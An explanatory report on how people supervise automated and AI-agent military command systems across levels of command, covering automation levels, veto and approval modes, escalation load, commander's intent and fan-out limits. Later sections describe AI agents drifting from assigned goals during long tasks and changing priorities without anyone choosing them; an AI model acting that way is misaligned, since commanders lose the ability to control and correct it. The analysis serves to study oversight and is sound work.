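# Human oversight of automated military command systems across levels of command

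## What does it mean to supervise an automated command system?

An automated command system is software that does part of the work of directing military forces. It may track friendly and enemy units, propose plans, assign tasks, or match targets to weapons. Air and missile defence crews have used such systems for decades because an incoming missile can leave too little time for discussion. The software has since spread to higher levels of command, and the US military now uses it in the headquarters that direct forces across whole regions of the world as well as in the cabin beside the launcher. At each level, someone is responsible for what the system does and must supervise it, which means giving it a task, watching the results, and stepping in when something goes wrong. How well people can do that depends on the kind of system, the level of command and the time available.

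### Command, control and echelons

Command and control are different activities. Command means setting the aim of an operation and the conditions under which forces may act, which includes deciding what to defend, how much risk to accept and when to open fire. Control means adjusting what those forces do as events unfold, by moving a unit, giving a target to a different launcher or calling off an attack. Armed forces divide both activities among echelons, the levels of the chain of command. A company (called a battery in artillery) is near the bottom. The battalion, brigade and division are above it, in that order, and a theatre headquarters directs everything in its region.

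*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes who operates Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence system. In each battery, an officer, an assistant and a communications operator staff a control station. The officer and the assistant deal directly with the automated system, and the officer's main job is to protect friendly aircraft. A battalion centre coordinates several of these stations and has some limited remote control over each. If an unidentified aircraft flies toward an airfield that the battery protects, the centre's staff may know something the crew does not, for instance that a friendly aircraft has lost its radio. A higher headquarters has already decided, perhaps days earlier, that the airfield is worth defending, which routes friendly aircraft will fly and when a crew can fire without asking.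 The higher headquarters mostly commands, the crew mostly controls, and the battalion does a good deal of both.

Automation can now enter all of these levels at once. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026, *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*) that the division's new command software puts incoming data into one shared layer that every echelon can open, from the commanding general down to the tactical level. This saves time, but it also means that one wrong entry can mislead both a general and a missile crew.

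### The supervisor's five roles

Supervisory control is the engineering term for directing a process through automation. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who introduced the term, took it from the management of people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the comparison in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. A human supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed action and summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's work.

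The supervisor is left with five roles, which form a cycle. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop; for the Patriot unit, that includes which area to cover and which threats to leave to the automation. Teaching (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instructing") means programming the plan into the machine, as a crew does when it enters the settings for identifying aircraft. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small corrections while it runs. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan, which an army does largely in the review after an exercise or a battle. The supervisor monitors and corrects in very short cycles, intervenes and gives new instructions in longer ones, and applies lessons to the next plan only after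 a long delay.

Much of a supervisor's influence comes before any intervention, although public argument about military AI mostly concerns who can stop the machine. If a crew enters the wrong identification settings, watching closely later may not save a friendly aircraft, because the screen will show it as hostile. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could hurt a mission. The group ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first, above tunnel vision. According to the study, a soldier may know which setting to change after a given message without knowing what the change does to the system. The ranking is a small group's opinion rather than a count of actual errors, but the group has direct experience of the work.

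Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish between strict and broad senses of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop itself under a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Its sensors detect a change, it acts, and its sensors pick up the effect. In the broad sense, the computer only condenses data for display, or turns a command into detailed steps without immediate feedback. The two can look the same to the supervisor because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer.

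A supervisor also cannot check everything. These systems are complex and partly run themselves, so nobody can be aware of every event at once, and even someone with full access to the information may not be able to weigh every factor in a decision. Sheridan and Hennessy propose a system that passes on only what a decision needs, raises alarms, and suggests courses of action. This is sensible, but it means the person judges the machine largely by information the machine itself provides.

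### Stages and levels of automation

Calling a whole system "automated" or "manual" doesn't show which parts of its work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) sorts military command tasks into the same four stages, and the response to the air threat can be divided the same way.

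| Stage | In command work | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Monitoring friendly forces, surveillance networks and messages | Observers report aircraft by radio | A radar searches and tracks continuously |
| Analysing | Merging reports into one picture | The crew compares reports on a map | Software labels each aircraft friend, enemy or unknown |
| Choosing | Planning, replanning, allotting resources | The crew decides which launcher takes which target | Software picks the match, subject to approval or veto |
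| Acting | Carrying out the decision | The crew carries out each step by hand | The system launches and guides the missile |

Parasuraman and colleagues describe the degree of automation with a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. The scale fits the choosing stage best. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the person learns of it afterwards, if at all. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

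A Patriot battery in which an operator must approve each launch is highly automated at the gathering stage, since the radar finds the aircraft, but the choosing stage is at level 5. In the mode where the operator can only veto a launch, the choosing stage moves to level 6, and nothing else in the system has to change. A headquarters could have the reverse arrangement, with officers typing in reports by hand and an algorithm using them to pick the best route.

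More automation at a given stage has drawbacks as well as benefits. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with only light filtering. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. In preliminary trials, military users found that the detailed display created too much work and that the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. A design that reduces the supervisor's workload may therefore also remove the information they would need to disagree with the system.

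### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses just three terms. A person is in the loop if each action needs their approval, on the loop if they watch and can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, and out of the loop if nobody can step in once the action has started. Patriot's approval mode puts the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, with roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues consider that too short for a crew to both rule out a false radar target and check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. They add that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode, and they connect problems in that mode with the 2003 friendly-fire incidents in which Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

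Labels such as "on the loop" can be misleading because they also apply to a crew that has a veto but too little time to use it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that vague talk of a human in the loop makes a system look good without explaining what the human does. They propose asking who is involved and at what point, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any real effect. They also trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to the machinery, whereas someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague is only told about things and isn't expected to act on them.

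They also claim that the loop metaphor does not suit decision systems at all, because the outcome does not flow back to where the data came from. This claim is weaker in air defence, where a missile battery has a real loop from radar to launcher and back to the radar. A planning tool in a headquarters is closer to the case they describe, but their questions apply to both systems.

The term "human in the loop" is still used loosely. In October 2026 Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that all the work of the command's new AI agents "right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", as the government-technology news site MeriTalk reports in *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that every machine team reports daily to its human team, which reviews its work. That may be enough for slow analysis, but when an agent acts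 within seconds, a daily review comes after the action. It is unclear from his remarks whether someone also approves each action beforehand.

### AI agents and Agent Network

Older command software follows rules that programmers and operators set in advance. An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools, a memory and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The model receives a goal, often in ordinary language, picks a tool, such as a database search, takes in the result, and picks the next step until it reaches an answer or a stopping condition. Defense One (2026) gives the everyday examples of running a scheduled search and carrying out an email campaign. An orchestrator is software that divides a larger task among several agents and combines their results.

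Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, describe what such a team might do in war. When a crude sensor picks up something odd, an alerting agent would immediately direct a better sensor to look, and planning agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test possible courses of action. Tadross and Jonker write for Scale AI, a company that builds these systems for the US military, so their account is partly a sales pitch. They describe the change as moving the human commander from in the loop to on the loop. In either position, the commander sees a combined answer that depends on many small choices, such as which source to search and what to leave out, that no person approved one by one.

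The US military's current example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The stated uses are battle management, decision support and targeting. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with three regional headquarters, the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The project builds on command-and-control software from Palantir, and a smaller firm, Lumbra, works on orchestration.

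The project may expand beyond the three commands. It aims to embed agents in command systems like Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and mission-control platform, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses Maven.

The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". It also promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation. US weapons policy separately requires human judgment over the use of force. Of the four stages, the promise of human control covers the action and the final part of choosing. The agents handle gathering, analysis and the earlier part of choosing, which determines the options a commander sees.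 The announcement does not specify how many options will arrive in a day, how long a commander will have for each, or how much of the underlying intelligence will come with them. A commander would formally be in charge of the decision whether they picked one of three options after an hour with the raw reports or in ten seconds from a summary.

Those two commanders differ partly in how much they have to watch, since one person can follow only so many machines, messages and proposals before some go unexamined. They also differ in how much time they have. An incoming missile may leave time for a veto, or it may leave people no control beyond the limits they set before it appeared. Supervision is also limited by evidence, because a supervisor who sees the battle mainly through the software has few independent ways to tell when the software is wrong. The reasons for relying on it therefore have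 to come largely from tests of the people and machines working together.

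## How can human control be layered across levels of command?

Armed forces have more units than one person can watch, so they divide supervision among levels of command. This arrangement can extend to machines, with crews supervising the machines and each headquarters supervising the level below it, so that nobody has to follow more than a few people or machines. The general at the top never sees most of what the machines do. The general's control depends on the instructions passed down the chain and the problems reported back up, and both can go wrong even when everyone in between works well.

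### The theory of multi-echelon systems

Engineers developed a general theory of layered control in the 1960s. Its founding text is *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems* (1970), by Mihajlo Mesarovic, D. Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara. According to *Multilevel systems*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, the theory addresses systems such as power grids and transport networks, which are too complex for one central program to control but whose parts depend on each other too much to run separately.

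The three engineers had presented the core of the theory a year earlier, in a congress paper in *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969), from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). The paper starts with two levels, in which several lower units act directly on the process and one higher unit acts only on the lower units. In a Patriot battalion, the crews would be the lower units and the battalion centre would be the higher one, leaving aside the centre's limited remote control over the stations. Stacking such pairs of levels gives a hierarchy of any height.

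Each lower unit has its own local problem, such as protecting one airfield with as few missiles as possible. There is also an overall problem, such as protecting the whole region. The higher unit adjusts the local problems so that solving them also solves the overall one, but it leaves the local decisions to the lower units. If it had to solve the overall problem by itself, the lower units would only pass on its orders, and there would be little point in having levels. The designer therefore has to find a coordination task that is much simpler than the overall problem but still guarantees the overall result.

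The higher unit can change the goal of the problem a lower unit solves. For example, the battalion might tell a battery to put a higher value on saving missiles, so that the battery leaves distant aircraft to its neighbour. The higher unit can also supply a forecast. If it tells the southern battery that the northern one will deal with everything from the north, the southern battery can plan on that basis. The overview from IEEE also describes constraints, such as a boundary that a battery may not fire across. The lower unit then solves its smaller problem within the constraint and reports its answer to the higher unit.

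The higher unit checks its adjustments by comparing what the lower units expect from each other with what they actually get. When it coordinates by forecasts, each battery chooses its best plan based on them, and the higher unit works out how those plans would affect the neighbours. If the plans would leave the northern battery with no missiles for the north, the forecast was wrong, and the higher unit revises it. When it coordinates by goals, each battery works out its own actions and which actions by its neighbours would suit it best. The higher unit keeps changing the goals until those actions match what the neighbours will do.

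In both methods, the higher unit monitors coordination between lower units and leaves the details within each one alone. A battalion officer needs to know if two batteries are about to fire at the same aircraft, or if each assumes the other will, but does not have to recheck every target a battery chooses.

Designers of software agents use the same idea. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes groups of agents that coordinate internally but act as one unit to outsiders. In its factory example, the agents that run the machines in one workshop form a group, and a plant-level agent coordinates the workshops. Each level therefore has only a few things to coordinate. The drawback is a fairly fixed structure, which suits a factory better than a force that regroups during a battle.

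### How good local decisions can produce a bad result

According to the IFAC paper, local problems leave out how units affect each other, and local goals usually conflict with the overall goal. One of its numerical examples shows how much this can matter.

Two units, A and B, each try to hold their output at 1 with as little effort as possible. Each unit tries to minimize the square of its effort plus the square of the distance between its output and 1. A's output is twice A's effort plus B's output, and B's output is twice B's effort minus A's output.

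Without coordination, each unit assumes that the other will act in its favor and picks the plan with the lowest penalty on that assumption. A assumes that B's output will be 1, and B assumes that A's output will be −1, so both expect to hit their targets exactly without any effort. But when neither makes an effort, the two equations force both outputs to 0. Each unit misses its target by 1, and the combined penalty is 2.

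The best joint plan has a total cost of only 2/3. A still makes no effort, B makes an effort of 2/3, and each output is 2/3. The higher unit can bring this about by changing the goals. It adds half the square of A's output to A's cost and subtracts the same amount from B's, so the changes cancel out in the total. Each unit then supplies exactly what the other's new goal calls for. Both units had calculated correctly under the original goals, but B had no reason to take on work that mostly helped the pair.

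In the Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave Israeli commanders an objective, a line of advance and a deadline, told them not to ask for more men or vehicles, and left them great freedom to improvise. At one point a brigade stood by while two others fought to take an objective. Dayan later blamed a lack of strong control.

Teams of AI agents can fail this way too. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a planning system whose orchestrator assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent may return a sound plan. But if the supply plan has the forces in one place on Tuesday and the strike plan has them somewhere else, the plans will not work together, and the fault appears only when the orchestrator combines them. In a human headquarters, staff officers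 might have noticed the conflict while talking to each other. That check is lost when the orchestrator does the coordination instead.

The theory does not guarantee that a good coordinator can fix this. According to IEEE, the proofs need assumptions about the structure of the local problems. Typically, each local problem must have a single best region that step-by-step adjustment can find, or the whole problem must split cleanly into parts. Even where matching forecasts would give the best result, no matching forecast may exist. The coordinator also reaches its answer through repeated rounds of adjustment, during which an enemy can change the problem.

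Military forces have one advantage over power grids. Athans (1980) points out in *System Theoretic Challenges and Research Opportunities in Military C3 Systems* that the movement of one ship or aircraft does not physically disturb the others. Units affect each other mainly by competing for the same resources and by having to act at the right place and time. A higher headquarters can therefore concentrate on shared resources and timing and leave much of the rest to the units.

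### Control loops inside each machine

Control is also layered below the crew, inside the machine. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of a drone as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. Around it, a navigation loop takes the drone to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of no-fly zones and threat areas. The outermost loop is mission management, where someone watches the sensors and decides how to respond to what they show. A separate loop monitors the health of the systems, and a busy operator attends to it only occasionally.

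A failure in an inner loop spreads outward. A drone that can't stay in the air can't follow its route, so it can't reach the target on time. The operator therefore has to give the innermost loop priority. Flying by hand leaves little attention for the route and the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link many Predator drone crashes to operators who were overloaded or attended to the wrong loop first.

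Automating the inner loops, for example with an autopilot, frees the operator to plan the mission and study the pictures. In a study by Dixon and colleagues that the 2007 paper reviews, automation helped operators with both the tasks it took over and unrelated tasks, whereas sound alerts helped only with the tasks they concerned. The reduced workload also lets one person manage several drones through a single mission display. Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one operator can run before some go too long without attention.

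According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, more automation can also reduce the operator's awareness of the situation, erode skills, encourage complacency and sometimes even add to the workload. An operator who no longer steers or navigates first sees a failure at those inner levels of control as a problem with the mission. If a drone arrives late, the cause could be a bad plan, a detour around a threat or a failing engine, and the operator has to work inward to find out which, while several drones may be waiting.

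Errors can also spread inward. If the mission loop has the wrong target, better navigation and flight loops make the drone more likely to reach it. In 2007, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues kept people in the mission loop because it called for judgment and abstract reasoning that automation generally could not supply. AI agents that propose plans now take over part of this loop too, which moves the person outward again, from managing missions to supervising the software that manages them. Each further level of command adds another, usually slower, loop around the rest. In industry, IEEE describes controllers that act in real time, controllers above them that adjust settings over minutes, and planners above those who schedule work over hours or days. A crew, a battalion and a theatre headquarters also work on progressively longer timescales.

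### What a higher level can do

A headquarters can influence the machines below it mainly by setting their goals, limiting what they do, allotting their resources, requiring reports and vetoing their decisions.

Goals come first because they shape everything that follows. Athans describes how senior commanders generally tell subordinates who is to do what, where, when and why, but let them decide how. He compares command to open-loop control, which fixes a course in advance, and compares control to feedback, which measures the result and corrects it. A plan fixed in advance still helps when the radios fail, because a platoon knows where its neighbours intend to be. Machines that lose contact with their supervisors can benefit from a shared plan in the same way.

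Limits include the rules of engagement, which set when forces may fire, and boundaries of place and time. A machine can store its limits onboard, so they hold even without a radio link. Resources are also a limit, since a battery with four missiles cannot fire a fifth, whatever its software recommends. This control is blunt, but it doesn't depend on the machine understanding anything.

Reports are harder to get right. *A Concept for Navy Command and Control in the Year 2000* (Halushynsky and Beam, 1984) used war games at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to model command at several levels. In the model, every commander above the lowest level cares about a wider area than the one they have prompt and accurate knowledge of. A subordinate may know more than their superior, for instance when a ship keeps radio silence to avoid detection.

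Asking for more reports doesn't solve this, since the superior couldn't read them all. The most important reports are those that contradict an assumption behind the plan. In Athans's example, the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese plan assumed that the American aircraft carriers were at Pearl Harbor, and the Japanese did not learn the size and position of the American force until the battle had started. A machine could store a list of such assumptions and report at once when one fails, but only for assumptions that somebody had thought to write down.

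A veto lets the higher level stay out of most decisions. Athans describes how the US Pacific Fleet put one commander over three others, who dealt with submarines, aircraft and surface ships. The senior commander "governs by negation", watching what the three intend to do and stepping in only if a decision looks wrong or two of them want the same resource. This requires expert subordinates and enough time for the senior commander to hear about a decision before it takes effect.

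The evidence for giving operators a veto over machines is mixed. In experiments reviewed by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, Ruff and colleagues found that operators with up to four drones did better when they had to approve each automated solution than when they could only veto it. But Cummings and Mitchell found that a veto could improve performance when operators scheduled high-level tasks for several drones. Requiring approval is hard to sustain as the number of decisions grows, because the supervisor must act on each one.

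A commander also has to decide how much control to leave to subordinates. Halushynsky and Beam list three options once the commander has settled on a response: delegate the matter to a subordinate, direct the subordinate to follow a specified course, or take direct control of the subordinate's forces, as might happen in a crisis. A shared data network makes direct control easier, since a general may be able to see and task a single drone from headquarters. But if the crew still thinks it controls the drone, both the general and the crew will be giving it orders. A layered system needs a plain rule about who has control at any moment, and the software should show both parties who that is.

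### Staffing and escalation

Suppose a force has 1,000 machines and each requires six human decisions an hour, for a total of 6,000. Suppose also that the span of supervision is ten, meaning that each supervisor oversees ten machines or ten subordinate supervisors. The force then needs 100 supervisors for the machines, 10 to oversee those 100, and 1 at the top.

Each of the 100 first-level supervisors receives 60 decisions an hour, or one a minute. The number that reaches higher levels depends on the escalation rate, the share of decisions that each level passes up. At 5%, the first level passes up 300 decisions an hour, and the second level passes 15 of those to the person at the top. At 20%, the first level passes up 1,200 an hour and the top person receives 240, or one every 15 seconds.

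| Level | People | Decisions per person per hour at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Top | 1 | 15 | 60 | 240 |

Going up one level multiplies each person's load by the span times the escalation rate. With a span of 10, the load halves at each step up if the escalation rate is 5% and doubles if it is 20%. At 10%, or one divided by the span, everyone in the chain is equally busy. Near that rate, a small change in how often crews escalate determines whether the general has the lightest load in the force or the heaviest.

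The rules for which decisions are escalated matter at least as much as the number of supervisors. Doubling the number of first-level supervisors would halve each one's workload, but if they still escalated 20% of decisions, 1,200 an hour would still go up and the top person would still receive 240. Cutting the span to five, with 200 supervisors at the first level, 40 at the second, 8 at the third and 1 at the top, would raise the total from 111 people to 249 and still leave the top person with 48 decisions an hour. Cutting the escalation rate to 5% with the original 111 supervisors would reduce the top person's load to 15 an hour.

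A low rate also carries a risk, because the person at the top sees only one decision in 400 at 5%, compared with one in 25 at 20%. Lower levels settle the rest, so a low rate is safe only if the right decisions reach the top. A crew could send its routine questions up, keep one doubtful attack to itself, and still meet the 5% target exactly. A better rule would name the kinds of decision that must go up whatever the rate, such as any strike near a hospital, and the kinds that a crew should settle alone.

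Planning can also reduce how much needs the commander's attention. Halushynsky and Beam treat it as a filter, in which staff prepare responses to the events they can foresee and only the others go to the commander. When 30 crews raise the same unforeseen question, an officer can answer it once with a new rule for all of them. The officer should see the 30 cases together, though, because giving the same hurried answer 30 times is not the same as making a considered rule.

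The example also assumes that escalations arrive at a steady rate, which won't happen in a battle. Many of the 1,000 machines may run the same software and encounter the same unexpected situation at the same moment. If the enemy starts jamming and the escalation rate rises from 5% to 20% for ten minutes, the top person receives 40 decisions in that time instead of the usual two or three. Staffing for the average hour would leave the headquarters short of people when the machines escalate the most decisions.

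### Commander's intent and what gets lost

A crew can escalate the right decisions only if it knows what the commander is trying to achieve. Armies convey this through commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The US Army added the idea to its doctrine in 1982, following the German tradition of *Auftragstaktik*, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and trust them to decide how. Under the army's 1993 field manual, the statement was supposed to be concise and understandable to people two levels down.

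The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements of commander's intent and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words. In one from a training exercise, a brigade commander wrote a long paragraph that mostly told each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander later asked what his own mission was, the brigade commander answered that another task force would not be able to get through unless the battalion got one particular task right. From that answer, the battalion learned much more than it had from the written paragraph about what to protect if things went wrong.

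Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, study intent as a problem of supervision at a distance. A remote supervisor gives plans to local actors, who adapt them to what they think the supervisor wants when the plans don't cover what happens locally. They tested how well this works in an experiment with four active-duty US Army battalions.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was simply practice in writing orders.

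An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer carry out its task but could still help achieve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what each company commander should do. The company commanders, who had not heard those answers, said what they would do. The statement of intent contained enough information to respond to both reports.

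With 16 company commanders and two reports each, the experiment produced 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53%. In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the same decision by coincidence. In three others, the two decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted the response because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches, or 34% of all episodes.

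The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and longer service did not seem to help them match their commander more often. How they used the order made more of a difference. The successful ones first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Most of the others did not refer to the intent. Some waited for more information, some stuck to their assigned task after it had stopped making sense, and one chose a move that could not be completed in time and would have exposed the company's flank. A few disagreed with their commander about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

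The experiment was small and done on paper. A mismatch is also not necessarily a bad decision, since a company commander may sometimes see a better option than the one the superior has in mind. The result is still sobering, because these officers shared a profession, training system and vocabulary, they had recently discussed the plan with their commander, and the intent had to pass down only one level.

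### Intent passed between AI agents

An AI agent can receive a commander's intent as text, just as a company commander does. In one scenario, Richard and colleagues imagine a system with agents at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. It turns strategic direction into specific guidance, divides resources among the levels, and alerts higher commanders to important local developments. It also changes priorities on its own as the situation develops. The agents exchange plain-language summaries of the situation through an orchestrator.

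Suppose the system moves a surveillance aircraft from the north of the area to the south. It may have received fresh intelligence about an attack in the south, in which case the commander would want the move. Or it may have misread the commander's intent and given the north too little weight. The two cases look the same to headquarters because the system issues the same order in both. The change then causes new taskings at the levels below, which carry them out just as efficiently when the change is a mistake. By the time the commander notices, several units may have reorganised around a priority that nobody chose.

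Summaries make this harder to detect because they tend to keep the instruction and drop the reason for it. An order might begin as "hold the bridge until Thursday so that the civilians can leave", reach the next level as "hold the bridge until Thursday", and reach the level below that as "bridge, top priority, until Thursday". If the civilians have all left by Tuesday, anyone with the original order can see that the unit is free for something else, but an agent with only the last summary can't. Even if each handover preserved the point of an order 90% of the time, three handovers would preserve it only about 73% of the time, assuming the errors were independent.

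Reports can also change as they move up the chain of command. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system passes on its own inferences along with actual observations without marking which is which. A "possible radar site" at the bottom could become a "radar site" two levels higher. They note that an error can gain authority from each agent that relays it, and that whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

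Richard and colleagues present these as illustrations based on the known properties of AI agents. They did not run an experiment, so there is no figure for agents to compare with the 34%. Agents might do better in some respects, because software can put the statement of intent in front of them at every decision, while the company commanders who failed mostly did not go back to it. But an agent may still come to give the statement less weight. Richard and colleagues cite research in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure from their surroundings.

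### Written limits, read-back and rehearsal

Armies have ways of narrowing the gap between what a commander means and what subordinates do, and some of them carry over to machines.

One approach is to turn part of the commander's intent into a written limit that separate software can enforce. Richard and colleagues describe tools that check an agent's proposed action just before it becomes a real command. If the rule is that nobody may commit the reserve without the commander's approval, the checker blocks any unapproved order to do so, whether or not the agent understood why the reserve matters. This protection is strong, but it only works for instructions that someone can state exactly. A checker cannot decide, for example, whether a move keeps the enemy guessing. Written limits can therefore prevent the worst results of an agent misreading the intent, but they do not correct the misreading.

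Better handovers can help distinguish the two cases that look alike. Instead of a free-form summary, each agent could pass on a record in a fixed format, stating who authorised a change, its purpose, the assumptions behind it and the report that prompted it. A commander who sees the surveillance aircraft move south could then look up that report. If the record cites none, the commander has reason to suspect a misreading. However, Richard and colleagues point out that automatic checks on handovers in general catch content that is malformed or out of range but miss content that is well formed but wrong.

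The army usually uses read-back to check that people understand their orders. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two forms. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain how they will carry out their tasks, so that the commander can correct misunderstandings before the operation. In a back brief, they go through the detailed plan, including its risks, timing and coordination with neighbouring units.

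Madison and colleagues support these briefings with a historical example. In the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, units relied on the radio instead of face-to-face briefings, and in the confusion an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit. That is a reason to take briefings seriously, but it does not measure how many errors they prevent. The experiment by Shattuck and Woods also suggests some caution, because its company commanders briefed their plans back to the battalion commander and most still failed to match the intent once the situation changed. There was no comparison group without briefings, so the briefings may have helped, but they were clearly not enough.

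Read-back may be an even weaker check on an AI agent. A language model can easily restate an order in new words, but a good restatement is little evidence of what the agent will do six hours later, when it has different information about the situation.

Rehearsal can test whether subordinates would make the decisions their commander wants. The method from the battalion experiment starts with three to five situation reports in which the plan no longer works but the commander's intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud about what each subordinate should do, the subordinates do the same separately, and they all compare the recordings. Comparing the reasoning as well as the final choices would reveal matches that happened by luck. All four battalion commanders found the exercise worthwhile, but the study did not test whether their subordinates' decisions matched theirs more often afterwards.

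A headquarters could put its agents through the same exercise before an operation. Staff could keep the commander's intent fixed, change one intelligence report at a time, and check whether the priorities change when, and only when, they should. They could also change a word of the intent to see how much the priorities depend on it. Software can run thousands of such cases, but the commander has to decide the right answer for each and has time for only a few. Staff would do best to spend that time on the situations in which the plan is most likely to fail.

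## How many machines can one supervisor handle?

The staffing example assumed that each first-level supervisor had ten machines and made one decision a minute. Whether a real person could keep up depends on how long each machine can run by itself and how long the person needs to correct it when it can't. Researchers have looked for the limit using a formula, simulators and a real swarm at a US Army training site. Their answers range from one machine per person to about a hundred.

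### The fan-out formula

The formula for fan-out comes from research on robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start with a single robot that a person has stopped watching, such as one that drives in a set direction until it reaches a tree. The robot's performance tends to fall while nobody attends to it, and neglect time is how long it takes to drop below the minimum the person will accept. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot working acceptably again, including working out what has gone wrong.

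Suppose a robot runs well for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. Each cycle lasts 11 minutes, so the robot takes up one eleventh of the person's time. A person with nothing else to do could fit in 11 such robots:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With these numbers, the result is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11 robots. The "plus one" is the robot the person is dealing with while the other ten run by themselves.

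Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes would raise the fan-out to 21, and so would halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. Olsen and Goodrich warn that such gains can be illusory. A cleverer robot may run longer unattended but need instructions that take much longer to write. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach its destination. The effort per robot also grows as robots are added, since the person has to remember what each one was doing.

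The result also depends on what the designer counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring how fast a robot approaches its goal, but note that a robot can approach quickly while driving into a dead end. By that measure, an armed drone flying efficiently toward the wrong building would need no attention. A fan-out of 11 might mean that one person can keep 11 drones in the air, or that one person can keep them on the right targets, which is a much stronger claim.

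Trust also affects how many robots one operator can handle. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) divide neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. If the robot can manage alone for 10 minutes but a nervous operator comes back after 4, the fan-out in practice is 5 instead of 11. If a trusting operator comes back after 15, the robot performs badly for 5 minutes before the operator returns. In their study, the two most common earlier models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

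### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that machines spend waiting. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

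Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each machine in the example waits 1 minute before the operator gets to it, the fan-out falls from 11 machines to 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

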